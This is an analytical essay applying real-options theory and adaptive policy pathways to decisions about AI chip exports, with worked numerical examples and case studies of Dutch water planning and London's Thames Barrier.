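Simulating many futures can show that reversible exports hold up better than irreversible ones, but it doesn't directly show how much benefit a government should give up to keep exports reversible, or whether it should postpone them. Real-options analysis addresses these questions by putting a value on being able to decide later. Economists first developed it for decisions about land and factories, and writers on AI policy have since used it to support very different conclusions.

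### Why delay can be valuable

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher brought the idea into environmental economics with *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the simplest version. A planner decides in each of two periods whether to develop a piece of land or preserve it. In the first period, the planner doesn't know which use will be worth more in the second, but will know by the time the second begins. Because development is permanent, the planner keeps both choices open only by preserving the land in the first period.

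Cost-benefit analysts usually replace the uncertain future benefits with their averages and pick the course with the higher total. (Fisher admits to having done this, like generations of colleagues.) This treats the later choice as if the planner had to make it today. Write *D* for the future benefit of developing, *P* for the future benefit of preserving, and E for an average over all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Then

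option value = E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*])

The left-hand side is what planners get if they learn before choosing, and the right-hand side is what they get if they choose first. Option value is never negative, because someone who has learned more can always make the same choice as before. It also doesn't depend on disliking risk, so a planner who cares only about average outcomes should still want to keep the choice open.

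Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in a 1994 book. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, illustrated it with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10 percent. If the firm builds now, its expected income is worth $1,100, for a profit of $300. It should go ahead under the rule that business schools usually teach. But if the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the expected profit is worth $386 today. Being able to wait is therefore worth $86. The firm loses a year's income by waiting, but it avoids paying $800 for a factory that may turn out to be worth $550.

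Waiting is not always better, even in this example. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the income lost by waiting would outweigh the protection against a fall in price. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) considered a more uncertain case, in which benefits and costs keep changing. It derived a formula for the best time to invest, and its simulations showed that the option to wait can be worth a significant amount. Calculations of this kind often imply that a firm should wait until a project is worth about twice what it costs.

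Fisher showed that the environmental and business versions of option value are mathematically equivalent. Both require an irreversible commitment and a chance to learn before making it. A government therefore gains from waiting only if it learns something in the meantime and is still free to act on it.

### Options to delay, expand, abandon and grow

The widget firm has an option to delay, and so does a government that can refuse an export licence this year and grant it next year. Not all other kinds of options favour caution.

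An option to expand lets somebody start small and do more if the results are good. Cave and Gibson (2023), in *Primary and secondary legislation*, give the example of Britain's charge for plastic bags. The charge began at 5p in large shops in October 2015. Use of the bags fell by more than 95 percent, and in May 2021 the government doubled the charge and extended it to all retailers. An exporter could similarly approve one modest data centre for a partner country and leave room for a larger one.

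An option to abandon lets the holder stop and save part of what would otherwise be lost. Staged exports combine this with an option to expand. The value of the option to abandon depends on how much the exporter could actually recover.

A growth option is an opportunity gained through an earlier investment. Pindyck notes that a substantial part of most firms' market value comes from what their reputation, technology or market position could let them do next. A first sale of chips to a country might earn little but lead to cloud contracts there and sales of several later generations of chips. The chance to gain a growth option is a reason to commit early, unlike an option to delay, which is a reason to wait. A government therefore can't decide whether to export based only on the advice to "keep options open".

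### Selling now or waiting a year

The numbers in this example are invented. A government can approve an export deal that it cannot reverse. If AI progress stays slow, the deal is worth 10. If takeoff is fast, the exporter loses 30, because another government then controls computing power that has become decisive. The probability of a fast takeoff is 0.2.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
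|---|---|---|
| Sell now, irreversibly | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 | 2 |
| Wait a year and learn for certain | 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 0 | 4.8 |
| Wait a year and detect half of fast takeoffs | 0.8 × 6 − 0.1 × 30 | 1.8 |
| Sell now, with the power to avoid half the loss | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 | 5 |

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve the deal because its expected value, 2, is positive. Suppose that waiting a year will reveal with certainty whether takeoff is fast, but that the buyer will meet some of its needs elsewhere in the meantime, reducing the slow-case gain from 10 to 6. The government then sells only if takeoff is slow, and the expected value rises to 4.8 (0.8 × 6). Waiting avoids an expected loss of 6 (0.2 × 30) but gives up an expected gain of 3.2 (0.8 × 4), so the government is better off by 2.8.

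The case for waiting does not depend on the probability being exactly 0.2. With these payoffs, waiting is better than selling now whenever the chance of a fast takeoff is above about 12 percent. Under the ordinary rule, the government would sell at any chance up to 25 percent, so between 12 and 25 percent it would make a profitable sale that it should delay. Above 25 percent, it would reject the deal for good, which is also a mistake if it can wait, because even at 30 percent a decision next year has an expected value of 4.2.

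The third row changes only the quality of the information. The year's evidence now reveals half of fast takeoffs, and in the other half the government sees nothing unusual, sells the chips and suffers the full loss. Waiting is worth 1.8, slightly less than selling now. An uneventful year lowers the chance of a fast takeoff only from 20 percent to 11 percent, too little to justify giving up two fifths of the gain. Waiting is better than selling now only if the evidence reveals more than 53 percent of fast takeoffs. That is a demanding standard, given how much of METR's evidence from inside Anthropic could be interpreted in several ways.

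In the fourth row, the government sells immediately but can stop deliveries or withdraw access, which avoids half the loss. This is worth 5, the highest figure in the table, because the exporter gets the full slow-case gain and reduces the damage in the fast case. The government could avoid half the loss, for example, by recognising half of fast takeoffs in time and preventing all the damage in those cases. With the same warning system, waiting was worth only 1.8. Poor warning therefore reduces the value of both waiting and a revocable sale, but it does not favour waiting, which also loses the government part of the market.

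The revocable sale's advantage over waiting, 5 against 4.8, is fragile. If buyers paid less for chips that the seller could switch off, and the slow-case gain fell below 9.75, waiting for certain knowledge would be better. The 5 also assumes that the government prevents all the damage in the fast takeoffs it recognises, which is optimistic once the chips are abroad. If it recognised half of fast takeoffs and could prevent only half the damage in those cases, the expected value would be 3.5, which is worse than waiting. The revocable sale's advantage over an irreversible sale is much more secure. With half the loss avoided, the revocable sale stays ahead until the slow-case gain falls to 6.25.

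Governments can also sell some chips now and more later, which the example does not allow. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the standard conclusions need changing when a developer can choose any amount of development instead of all or none. If the first few thousand chips secured most of the customer relationship and posed little of the danger, selling those and holding back the rest could do better than every row of the table.

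### Waiting can be irreversible too

The example assumes that most of the market is still there after a year. If the slow-case gain were below 2.5 instead of 6, the government should sell at once, even if waiting would give it certain knowledge. Customers who have built data centres around a rival's chips and trained their staff to use them may not come back when the exporter is ready. Pindyck uses the term hysteresis for an effect that outlasts its cause. For example, foreign firms that entered the United States market because the dollar was strong kept selling there after it weakened. A temporary export ban could similarly have a lasting effect on market share.

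Growth options make waiting even less attractive. Suppose an early sale would lead to later business worth another 3.5 if progress is slow, and a government that waited would lose that business. Selling irreversibly is then worth as much as waiting for certain knowledge, and worth more if the later business is worth more than 3.5. If the same business would still be available next year, it gives the exporter no reason to hurry. Advocates of diffusion therefore need to show that the first supplier keeps the customer. The cost of switching cloud providers partly supports this, but nobody has measured that cost for national AI systems.

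Environmental economists call the value of waiting "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The OECD points out that benefits and policy costs can both be irreversible. In export policy they often are, so an analyst who calls refusing a sale "waiting" and allowing one "commitment" has already assumed that only the sale is irreversible.

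The value of waiting also depends on how society learns about a technology's risks. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns about these risks over time, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows, however, that if regulators discover harms mainly by watching people use AI, they learn little by waiting. Faster adoption is then generally better in the model, particularly when society can reverse it.

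Whether it is worth delaying chip exports depends on what a government wants to learn. It can learn about the speed of AI progress by watching the leading laboratories, whether or not it sells chips abroad, but it can't learn much about how well a particular partner guards chips until that partner has some. The government may therefore learn more about the partner from a small early sale than from a year's delay, while the delay is more useful for learning about the speed of AI progress.

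### Why financial formulas do not carry over

Traders can often price an option without agreeing on any probabilities. A divided cabinet would find such a method very useful, but it does not work in every case.

In Cave and Gibson's example, a proposed regulation costs £125 million and will bring benefits next period of either £200 million or £80 million. A share that trades at £120 today will be worth £200 in the good case and £80 in the bad one. A million of these shares would match the benefits in both cases, so the benefits must be worth £120 million today, and adopting the regulation now loses £5 million.

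Now suppose that Parliament gives ministers a power to adopt the rule later, once the benefits are known. They will use it only in the good case, for a net gain of £75 million, and otherwise get nothing. An investor could produce the same results by buying 625,000 shares for £75 million, borrowing £47.6 million of the price at 5 percent interest. In the good case the shares are worth £125 million and the investor repays £50 million, leaving £75 million. In the bad case the shares are worth £50 million, all of which goes to repaying the loan. The investor puts in £27.4 million of their own money, so the power to decide later must be worth the same amount.

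This calculation does not use the probability of the good case, because the share price already reflects what traders collectively believe. But no traded asset tracks what a fast takeoff would do to a country's security. Nvidia's shares respond to demand for AI, and they might rise in the same future in which the exporter suffers its loss. Investors also cannot spread the risk of an event that could upset the whole economy and the balance of military power.

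Cave and Gibson propose that where no suitable asset exists, analysts can treat the decision itself as the asset. To estimate its value, they must then choose a model and, in most cases, probabilities, which brings back the disagreements that a market price would have avoided. Pindyck's alternative is to calculate the expected value of each course of action and pick the highest, as in the sell-or-wait example. In the widget example, this gives the same $386 as the pricing formula, but only because investors there can spread the risk.

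A real-options analysis of AI policy is a decision tree with stated probabilities, and it is as vulnerable to deep uncertainty as any other decision tree. Analysts can still use it the way they would use robust decision making, to find the probability at which the best choice changes. If waiting a year would reveal for certain how fast takeoff will be, a minister who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 15 percent and one who puts it at 40 percent should both be willing to wait.

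### Should regulators hold off, start with caution or build capacity?

Most work applying real options to AI concerns domestic regulation, where the commitment is a law. The reasoning carries over to exports fairly easily, because the disputes there are also about what a government can undo and how it learns.

In *The Value of Waiting*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) responds to the complaint that AI is developing faster than the law. Rinehart argues that regulators have a real option, since they can act now or hold their authority in reserve until they know where the problems are. A new law should therefore have to justify both its direct costs and the flexibility it removes. The public has some protection in the meantime, because the federal government already has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents relevant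 to AI, along with consumer-protection and product-recall powers. Rinehart's main target is hurried state legislation.

This argument holds only if laws are hard to reverse. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions*, a comment on draft guidance for US federal agencies, offers some evidence that they are. It cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that 67.4 percent of American regulations have never been updated. It also notes that Congress several times extended parts of the USA Patriot Act of 2001 that were due to expire in 2005. The Deloitte figure is only suggestive, since some old rules may work well enough without changes.

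The main objection to Rinehart is in the draft guidance that the comment quotes, which warns that postponing a rule can be especially costly when the rule would prevent irreversible harm. The theory favours delay if the law is irreversible and prompt action if the harm is. The Center for Growth and Opportunity accepts that waiting is not always right and wants agencies to make this comparison openly. The International Center for Law & Economics, which also uses option value to argue for restraint, recommends that AI rules expire automatically unless lawmakers renew them. If automatic expiry worked, it would weaken the case for restraint, because a law that lapses on its own is much less of a commitment.

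Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, think policymakers should err on the side of caution because AI might cause near-existential damage. But they also treat regulation as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. Governments would monitor the effects of their rules and reopen decisions as evidence came in. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* similarly recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies.

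Gibson's earlier paper with Cave shows how this could work. Gibson chaired the committee that reviews the British government's estimates of what its regulations will cost. In the paper's simplest example, a rule is equally likely to gain £100 million or lose £120 million, so on average it loses £10 million. Parliament could instead pass a limited law first. This law has a one-third chance of gaining £10 million, and otherwise loses £10 million and goes no further. If it succeeds, ministers extend it, with a two-thirds chance of gaining another £90 million and a one-third chance of losing £110 million. Cave and Gibson calculate an average gain of £5.56 million. Their figures give about £4.4 million, but the conclusion holds, because the cheap trial still turns an expected loss into an expected gain.

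They also say that governments rarely use the approach. The example depends on ministers abandoning the policy after a bad result, and the Deloitte figure suggests they may not. If they always went on to the full rule, the policy would again lose £10 million on average. A cautious government gains no option value if it never revisits its rules, whatever it wrote in the original assessment.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, Institute for Law & AI, 2026) proposes that governments avoid overregulating AI for now but, rather than simply waiting, build up their ability to regulate it well later. This means reporting rules for the most advanced models, audits, whistleblower protections, expert staff and better security for model weights. The paper also recommends flexible rules, including "if-then" commitments that take effect only when a stated condition is met.

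California's failed AI bill SB 1047 illustrates the worry about rigid laws. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, a sensible limit when the legislature passed the bill in 2024. Within months, DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying R1. Lawmakers would have needed a new bill to correct the limit, but an agency with the power to change it could have done so much faster.

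Their case rests on four assumptions: transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, nobody knows what it will be able to do or how to govern it, a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and building the capacity for that oversight takes years. They differ most clearly from Rinehart on the last assumption.

| | Hardest to undo | How the government learns | What it should do now |
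|---|---|---|---|
| Rinehart | A badly designed law | By seeing where problems arise | Rely on existing law |
| Gibson and Tang | Severe harm from AI | By monitoring rules in force | Regulate cautiously and revise |
| Winter and Bullock | Years lost before building capacity | Through reports, tests and expert staff | Build capacity, postpone most restrictions |

Rinehart thinks the government already has its option and should avoid using it up. Winter and Bullock think that much of the option does not yet exist. A legal power to regulate AI is worth little without people who understand the models, and an agency cannot hire and organise them in the few months that a fast takeoff might last. Winter and Bullock have the better argument here, and Rinehart comes close to conceding it by writing that, for existential risks, "detection is more important than prevention". Detection requires tests,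 reports and specialists, so even somebody who wants to postpone restrictions has a reason to pay for these things now. The sell-or-wait example also shows that the value of waiting depends on detection, since waiting is worse than selling immediately if the evidence reveals only half of fast takeoffs.

Rinehart makes a stronger argument about the drawbacks of flexibility. When the government holds a power in reserve, companies are less certain what it will do. Pindyck found that uncertainty particularly discourages investments that firms cannot reverse, and suggested that stability and credibility may matter more than tax incentives. Winter and Bullock say their measures would have a negligible effect on innovation, which is plausible for reporting rules but less so for broad powers that an agency could use unpredictably. If-then rules reduce the problem because companies know in advance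 what would trigger a restriction. Foreign chip buyers have the same concern about licences that the seller can revoke.

### Does the case for almost unlimited spending follow?

Winter and Bullock go much further than recommending more staff and better information, setting almost no limit on the money, effort and political capital a government should devote to keeping its options open. They argue that even if a measure has a 95 percent chance of wasting money, a 5 percent chance of some improvement in how society handles the most important invention in history would justify the cost a thousand times over.

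That conclusion doesn't follow unless we know how large the improvement is. Suppose that handling AI well instead of badly is worth $100 trillion to a country (an invented figure), and that a measure has a 5 percent chance of working. If it works, it raises the chance of handling AI well by 0.01 percentage points. Its expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.0001 × $100 trillion, or $500 million, so the government should pay $400 million for it but not $1 billion. For the expected benefit to be a thousand times a $1 billion price, the measure would have to raise the chance of handling AI well by 20 percentage points if it worked. Some measures might do that, but having "some positive impact" is a far weaker condition.

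Option theory also limits how much it is worth paying in total to keep options open. Hanemann showed that option value can never exceed the value of the information in the decision as a whole. In the sell-or-wait example, perfect and immediate knowledge of takeoff would raise the expected value from 2 to 8, so it is worth at most 6 to a government. This limit covers all sources of information together, so a second agency giving the same perfect warning would add nothing. The real stakes are much higher than in the example, and so is the limit, but each additional measure is still worth only what it adds to the others.

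In one respect the example supports Winter and Bullock. If the government has to choose between selling irreversibly now and waiting a year, a warning system that catches half of fast takeoffs is worth nothing, because the government would do better to sell at once and ignore it. A system that catches all of them is worth 2.8. A cautious budget that covers half of what is needed could therefore be a complete waste, and might be the worst choice. If sales are revocable, even a weak warning gives the government a chance to reduce the damage, and every additional 10 percent of fast takeoffs that the system catches in time is worth up to 0.6. But the government must also be able to act on a warning, so beyond some point it would gain more by spending on enforcement than on better detection.

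The 95-to-5 calculation also counts only waste and success, when capacity can do harm. Winter and Bullock recognise that governments might use AI powers to entrench themselves or punish opponents, so they leave out any large expansion of emergency powers, even though such powers would be among the most useful in a sudden crisis. A 5 percent chance of improving the most important transition in history is much less attractive alongside a 5 percent chance of making it worse. Winter and Bullock make a similar point against strict precaution, arguing that AI's possible benefits may be just as unlimited as its risks. If that rules out a simple argument for restriction, it also rules out a simple argument for spending.

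In a shorter version of the case published in July, Bullock (2026) concedes that new powers might be abused and that people may disagree about when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. One reader raised an obstacle that money would not remove, objecting that expert agencies would be hard to build in the United States after a Supreme Court ruling in June that, by the reader's account, ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence.

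AI expertise and political capital may be tighter constraints than money. Winter and Bullock report that private employers can pay AI experts many times what governments offer, and that government hiring is slow. Political capital is scarcer still, since by their count only 27 bills became law in the United States in 2023. A government that uses its influence to secure AI audits has less left for chip enforcement, electricity supply or pandemic defence. Advocates of each of these could also claim a 5 percent chance of preventing a disaster, so a finance minister cannot use that argument to rank them.

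Even if these objections are right, several of the measures are cheap enough to be worthwhile without a thousandfold return. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the Trump administration dropped would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. Britain's AI Security Institute receives roughly ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, so the United States could spend far more and still spend less than Britain. Staff take years to recruit and train, so a government that delays this spending until the danger is obvious may not have time to use it.

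The same reasoning can set a budget for export policy. In the sell-or-wait example, making the sale reversible enough to avoid half the loss raises its expected value from 2 to 5, so the exporter should pay up to 3 for the inspectors, contracts and technical controls required. At a 5 percent chance of a fast takeoff, these arrangements would be worth only 0.75. At 40 percent they would be worth 6, but the sale's expected value would still be zero, so the government would have no reason to sell until it learned more.

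## How do adaptive policy pathways plan a change of course in advance?

A government that has kept its exports reversible still has to decide what would make it reverse them and what it would do instead. Planners who use adaptive policy pathways decide both before the policy starts.

Most of the experience with adaptive pathways comes from flood defence and water supply. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) combined two older methods into a ten-step procedure and tried it on the Dutch part of the Rhine delta.

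### Drawing the map

The planners first define measurable objectives. They then compare these with what would happen in various futures if policy stayed the same, and any gap means that they need to act. Next, they list possible actions and identify each one's tipping point, the conditions under which it no longer meets the objectives. The date when those conditions arrive is the action's sell-by date. A dyke that can cope with half a metre of sea-level rise has the same tipping point in every scenario, but its sell-by date comes much sooner if the sea rises fast. A rough estimate of the date is enough, such as 50 years away, with 40 as the earliest and 60 as the latest.

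Once an action reaches its tipping point, planners have to replace it with another, and a sequence of such actions is a pathway. Planners draw the pathways like the lines of a metro map, with a terminal where a policy stops working and transfer stations where they can change to another. In Haasnoot and colleagues' simplest example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and there are four possible replacements. Two would work for the rest of the century in any scenario, and a third would work for only about five years. The fourth would work for the rest of the century in every scenario except one, in which planners would have to switch again. Every route on the map meets the minimum standard, so planners use a scorecard to compare them on cost and side effects.

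Next the planners pick two to four preferred routes that suit people with different values, and note where these diverge. Until then, people who disagree about the destination can follow the same plan. The planners also choose signposts to track and triggers for switching routes. The finished plan lists what to do now, what else to do now just to keep later routes open, and what can wait.

A replacement can rarely start on the day its predecessor fails, so planners have to count backwards:

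latest decision date = sell-by date − lead time

Suppose the sell-by date is between years 40 and 60 and the replacement takes 15 years to build. Planners who want the replacement ready in time even in the fastest scenario must decide by year 25. If they plan for the average of 50, they will wait until year 35, and the replacement will arrive ten years late in the fastest scenario.

### Hedging, shaping and contingent actions

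Dynamic adaptive planning, which Haasnoot and colleagues call Adaptive Policymaking, is one of the two older methods. Planners start with a single basic plan, look for ways it could fail, and build in some protection from the beginning. They take mitigating actions against likely harm and hedging actions against uncertain harm. Shaping actions are meant to make success more likely, and seizing actions exploit opportunities that the planners expect. An AI exporter could hedge against a partner changing sides by keeping some of the partner's chips in data centres under its own supervision. It could shape the outcome by paying for better security at the partner's own sites.

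Planners take contingent actions only when a trigger is reached. Some of these actions protect the basic plan without changing it, some correct it, and some take advantage of good luck. If the plan's basic assumptions no longer hold, the planners start again.

According to Haasnoot and colleagues, the method's weakness is that it gives little guidance on whether to hedge against a danger now or prepare a response for later. Planners can base part of that decision on lead time. If the response takes longer than the warning allows, waiting for a trigger is pointless, and they must either act now or accept the risk. Often they can split the response, doing the slow part in advance and leaving the quick part until it is needed. A minister needs only a day to sign an order suspending chip deliveries, but the order may achieve little unless, before the sale, the exporter negotiated the right to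 suspend them.

### The Dutch delta

Two thirds of the Netherlands is vulnerable to flooding from the sea or large rivers. After the flood of 1953, the Dutch took about half a century to strengthen their dykes and build dams and storm barriers, according to Climate Change Post. In 2007 the government set up a commission to plan ahead of the next disaster, and its advice led to a Delta Act and the current Delta Programme. The programme's head said in 2010 that the aim was to keep options open and avoid lock-in.

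Haasnoot and colleagues tested their method on the IJsselmeer, a large lake that stores fresh water for much of the country. They defined success as a century with no floods, no harm to nature and a water shortage no more than about once in ten years. Their scenarios had the sea rising by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100 and the population, then 16 million, changing to 12 or 24 million. They estimated that the existing policy would last about 30 years. These are some of the possible successors:

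| Action | Estimated sell-by date |
|---|---|
| Raise the lake slightly in spring (+0.1 m), using existing structures | 2050–2060 |
| Use water more efficiently in the surrounding regions | 2050–2070 |
| Raise the lake further (+0.6 m) and adapt the structures | 2070–2090 |
| Raise the lake a lot (+1.1 m) and adapt the structures | After 2100 |
| Grow crops that tolerate salt or drought | After 2100 |

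A decision about floods could close some of these routes. As the sea rises, the Dutch can let the lake rise with it, so that surplus water still drains out by gravity, or they can hold the lake at its present level and install large pumps. If they choose pumps, they lose every water-supply route that depends on a higher lake.

The team drew preferred routes for people who trust government control, people who put nature and equity first, and people who favour markets. The routes diverge later, but all three groups could accept more efficient water use as a first step. The large rise in the lake's level would not be necessary before about 2080. To keep it possible, officials could restrict building around the lake and, when a sluice needed replacing, build one that could handle a different water level.

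The government would monitor the sea, the climate and the demand for water, and choose further signposts with the regional water boards and farmers' representatives. But the study set no numerical triggers and did not specify who could order a switch. It relied on expert judgement and earlier model results because no model of the delta was fast enough. Newer model runs then suggested that the existing policy could meet the once-in-ten-years standard for about 50 years instead of 30, although the weather had not changed.

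By 2013 the Delta Programme had included the example in its guide for planners and was developing its own pathways for floods and fresh water. This is decent evidence that officials find the method usable, but it is no evidence either way on whether a government will switch when the time comes, since the first switch was decades away on these estimates.

### The Thames Estuary

London's plan has been through a full cycle of review. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, began work in 2002 on a plan for the tidal Thames up to 2100. London's main protection is the Thames Barrier, a row of ten steel gates raised to keep high tides out of the city. Its designers meant it to last until 2030 and to withstand a flood expected once in 1,000 years, according to Canada in Changing Climate's *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise*.

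The Environment Agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2012) postponed major changes until 2070 because the Agency's studies had found more spare capacity in the system than previously realised. Until then, the Agency and its partners would maintain the river walls and raise them in stages. The plan offered four options for the end of the century: improving the existing system, storing tidal floodwater, building a new barrier, or building a new barrier with locks.

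The Environment Agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, the number of people and buildings at risk, wildlife habitat and the condition of the defences. According to its *Taking an adaptive approach*, it reviews them every five years and updates the plan every ten. In response to consultation on the draft, it added an indicator for other major changes, such as a new government policy or a development on the site of a possible barrier.

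The most important threshold turned out to be the number of times the Thames Barrier can close each year and still be maintained. Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, put the limit at an average of 50, because engineers need time to service the gates. In the winter of 2013–14, heavy rain swelled the river at the same time as surges came in from the sea, and the Barrier closed 50 times. Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier's extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long term flood plans* (2014) called this the first breach of the limit, and London's mayor, Boris Johnson, asked for a review. But a limit on the average allows for an exceptional year, so a trigger based on that winter's count alone would have been a false alarm.

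The ten-year review found that the sea was rising about as fast as the original plan had assumed, so there was no reason to change the 2070 date. However, *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that the Barrier was being used more often, which suggested raising the walls upstream sooner. With higher walls, operators can let more high tides through and close the gates less often. Brand, who works at the Environment Agency, and Haigh, an oceanographer, simulated future closures using sea level, storm surges, tidal cycles, river flow and the accuracy of forecasts. Their results led the Agency to bring the deadline for raising the walls forward by 15 years. The Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes the other changes.

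| Milestone | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose what replaces the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the replacement working | 2070 | 2070 |

In its announcement, the Environment Agency attributed the earlier dates to accelerating sea-level rise. That is compatible with the review if the original plan already allowed for acceleration. But officials who compared only the measured sea level with the 2012 projections would have had no reason to move the upstream deadline.

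The last two rows show the effect of lead time. The replacement is still due in 2070, but the Agency now allows 30 years from choosing it to having it ready, up from 20. It also raised its estimate of planning time for the downstream walls from five years to between 10 and 15, so planning must begin by 2030 at the latest to meet the 2040 deadline, even without counting construction time. The hydrologist Hannah Cloke would like a decision on the Barrier before 2040, and points out in PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* that it took 31 years after the 1953 flood to get the existing one.

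Cloke may be right. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials now expect to need a replacement between 2050 and 2060, at a cost of at least £20 billion, according to the IET, a professional body for engineers. Greenwich Wire (2026) attributes this to heavier use of the gates than expected. This is a press report, not a revision of the plan. But if the dates are right and the work still takes 30 years, the government should choose a replacement between 2020 and 2030. Part of that period has already passed, so updating the plan every ten years may be too slow even for flood planning.

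So far the Agency has changed its timetable and its list of options but has not switched pathways. The 2012 plan favoured either upgrading the existing Barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. By 2023 the costs and benefits of all the options had moved much closer together, so keeping the others open had been worthwhile. The Agency therefore put them back on the list and promised to reassess them by 2030.

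No threshold changes the plan automatically. The Agency monitors the indicators and proposes new dates, and councils and landowners have to do some of the work. Government approval also mattered, since the environment ministry signed off the original plan. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the pathways method, because a conventional plan might have changed too. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, one plan cannot prove that a planning method works without a competing plan running alongside it.

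### A pathway map for AI exports

No government seems to have published a pathway map for AI exports, so the one below is invented. Its objective is to keep a rival from gaining decisive computing power in a fast takeoff while keeping most partner countries on the exporter's technology. The starting policy is staged exports to partners, with controls on chipmaking equipment and on sales of advanced chips to the rival. One tipping point is a credible warning that a fast takeoff has begun. The other is the rival's ability to make enough good chips for itself and for foreign customers without imported equipment.

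| What has happened | Successor policy | Moves that would close the route |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-takeoff warning only | Freeze: stop deliveries, restrict foreign use of supervised data centres, tighten security for model weights | Handing over chips with no means of control; guaranteeing deliveries for years |
| Rival's chip supply only | Compete: sell widely to partners, help finance their data centres, protect only what the rival still lacks | A long ban that leaves partners dependent on the rival's chips and software |
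| Both | Guard: protect weights, reserve computing power for the country and its close allies, seek limits with the rival | Letting the rival copy the weights; having no channel for negotiation |

If neither condition has occurred, the exporter continues with staged exports. A government with this map need not commit permanently to either freezing, which is a frontier-first strategy, or competing, which is an adoption-first one, but it has to avoid closing either route by accident. Trade negotiators might rule out a freeze by promising a partner ten years of deliveries in return for something unrelated to AI, much as Dutch engineers could rule out a higher lake by installing pumps.

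The order of events also matters. If the warning comes first, the government freezes exports. If the rival later becomes self-sufficient in chips, the exporter then moves to the guard policy with most of its recent production still at home. If self-sufficiency comes first, the exporter has spent years selling as widely as it can, and much of its computing power is in other countries when the warning arrives. The table has one row for both cases, but the government would start from a much weaker position in the second. It could improve that position by keeping some of the chips it sells under supervision even while it competes.

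If the warning proves false, the government can end a freeze and resume its earlier course, but only until partners have settled on other suppliers. A freeze should therefore have a date by which the government must renew or end it.

The lead-time formula gives very different deadlines for the two tipping points. Suppose the rival will become self-sufficient in four to ten years and the exporter needs two years to expand production and arrange finance for wide sales. To be ready in the fastest case, the exporter must decide by the end of year two, so it has time to study the evidence. Now suppose a fast takeoff lasts nine months and stopping deliveries takes six. Officials have three months from the start of takeoff to recognise it and give the order. If preparation cuts the stopping time to one month, they have eight months.

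Most of that preparation has to happen under the starting policy. The government needs legal authority to suspend licences, contracts that allow suspension, and a way of controlling chips already abroad. Like the Dutch building rules and stronger sluices, these cost something now and are useful only if the route is ever needed. Advocates of control and advocates of diffusion could perhaps agree on them as a first step, since wide exports remain available. But someone who thinks buyers will refuse chips under such terms would say the preparation itself closes the wide-export route.

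### Does the method work for something faster than the sea?

In the highest Dutch scenario, the sea rises about a centimetre a year on average. Nine years passed between the Barrier's record winter and the Agency's new deadlines, and London came to no harm. But Cotra's forecast of AI's progress on software tasks was out of date within two months. A government that reviewed its export policy every five years could miss a fast takeoff, so it would have to monitor AI progress continuously and review the policy when events warranted it.

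It would also have to remove the dates from the map. A tipping point is a condition, and only the sell-by date requires a forecast of when it will be met. Two ministers can agree that staged exports stop working once the rival can supply itself and the world, even if one expects this in five years and the other in 20. This part of the method transfers well to AI, where people disagree so much about timing. Lead times are still measured in months, however, so officials need some idea of the shortest warning they could get. If that might be less than the time they need to respond, they can't wait for the trigger before they start.

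Slow change can also be hard to detect. Haasnoot and colleagues point out that peak river flows vary so much from year to year that planners struggle to see climate change in them, and they suggest watching steadier things such as land use and sea level. The Thames planners have tide gauges and a count of every barrier closure, but the best evidence about the pace of AI research is inside companies, and METR could publish only part of what it saw at Anthropic. A rival can also conceal its chip production. An export plan would therefore have to arrange early on to obtain these measurements, before anyone could set a sensible trigger.

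The sea rises at the same rate whether or not London builds a barrier, but people respond to water plans. Planners already allow for some of this. Haasnoot and colleagues include farmers' own adjustments among the things to monitor, and higher walls on the Thames reduce the number of barrier closures, which is itself a signpost. But no farmer gains by deceiving the planners about crops, whereas a rival that knew the trigger for a change in export policy could hide its progress or stop just short of the trigger. A customer who expected a freeze could also stockpile chips.

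Responding to one tipping point can also shift the other, which the water maps do not allow for. If Huang is right about China, a freeze speeds up the rival's chip industry and brings the second tipping point closer. If Amodei is right, a freeze hardly changes the date. Analysts could draw the map once under each belief and look for first steps that appear on both. Preparing to suspend deliveries quickly would probably be one of them, but a long freeze on weak evidence probably would not, because under Huang's view it could close off the route to wide exports.

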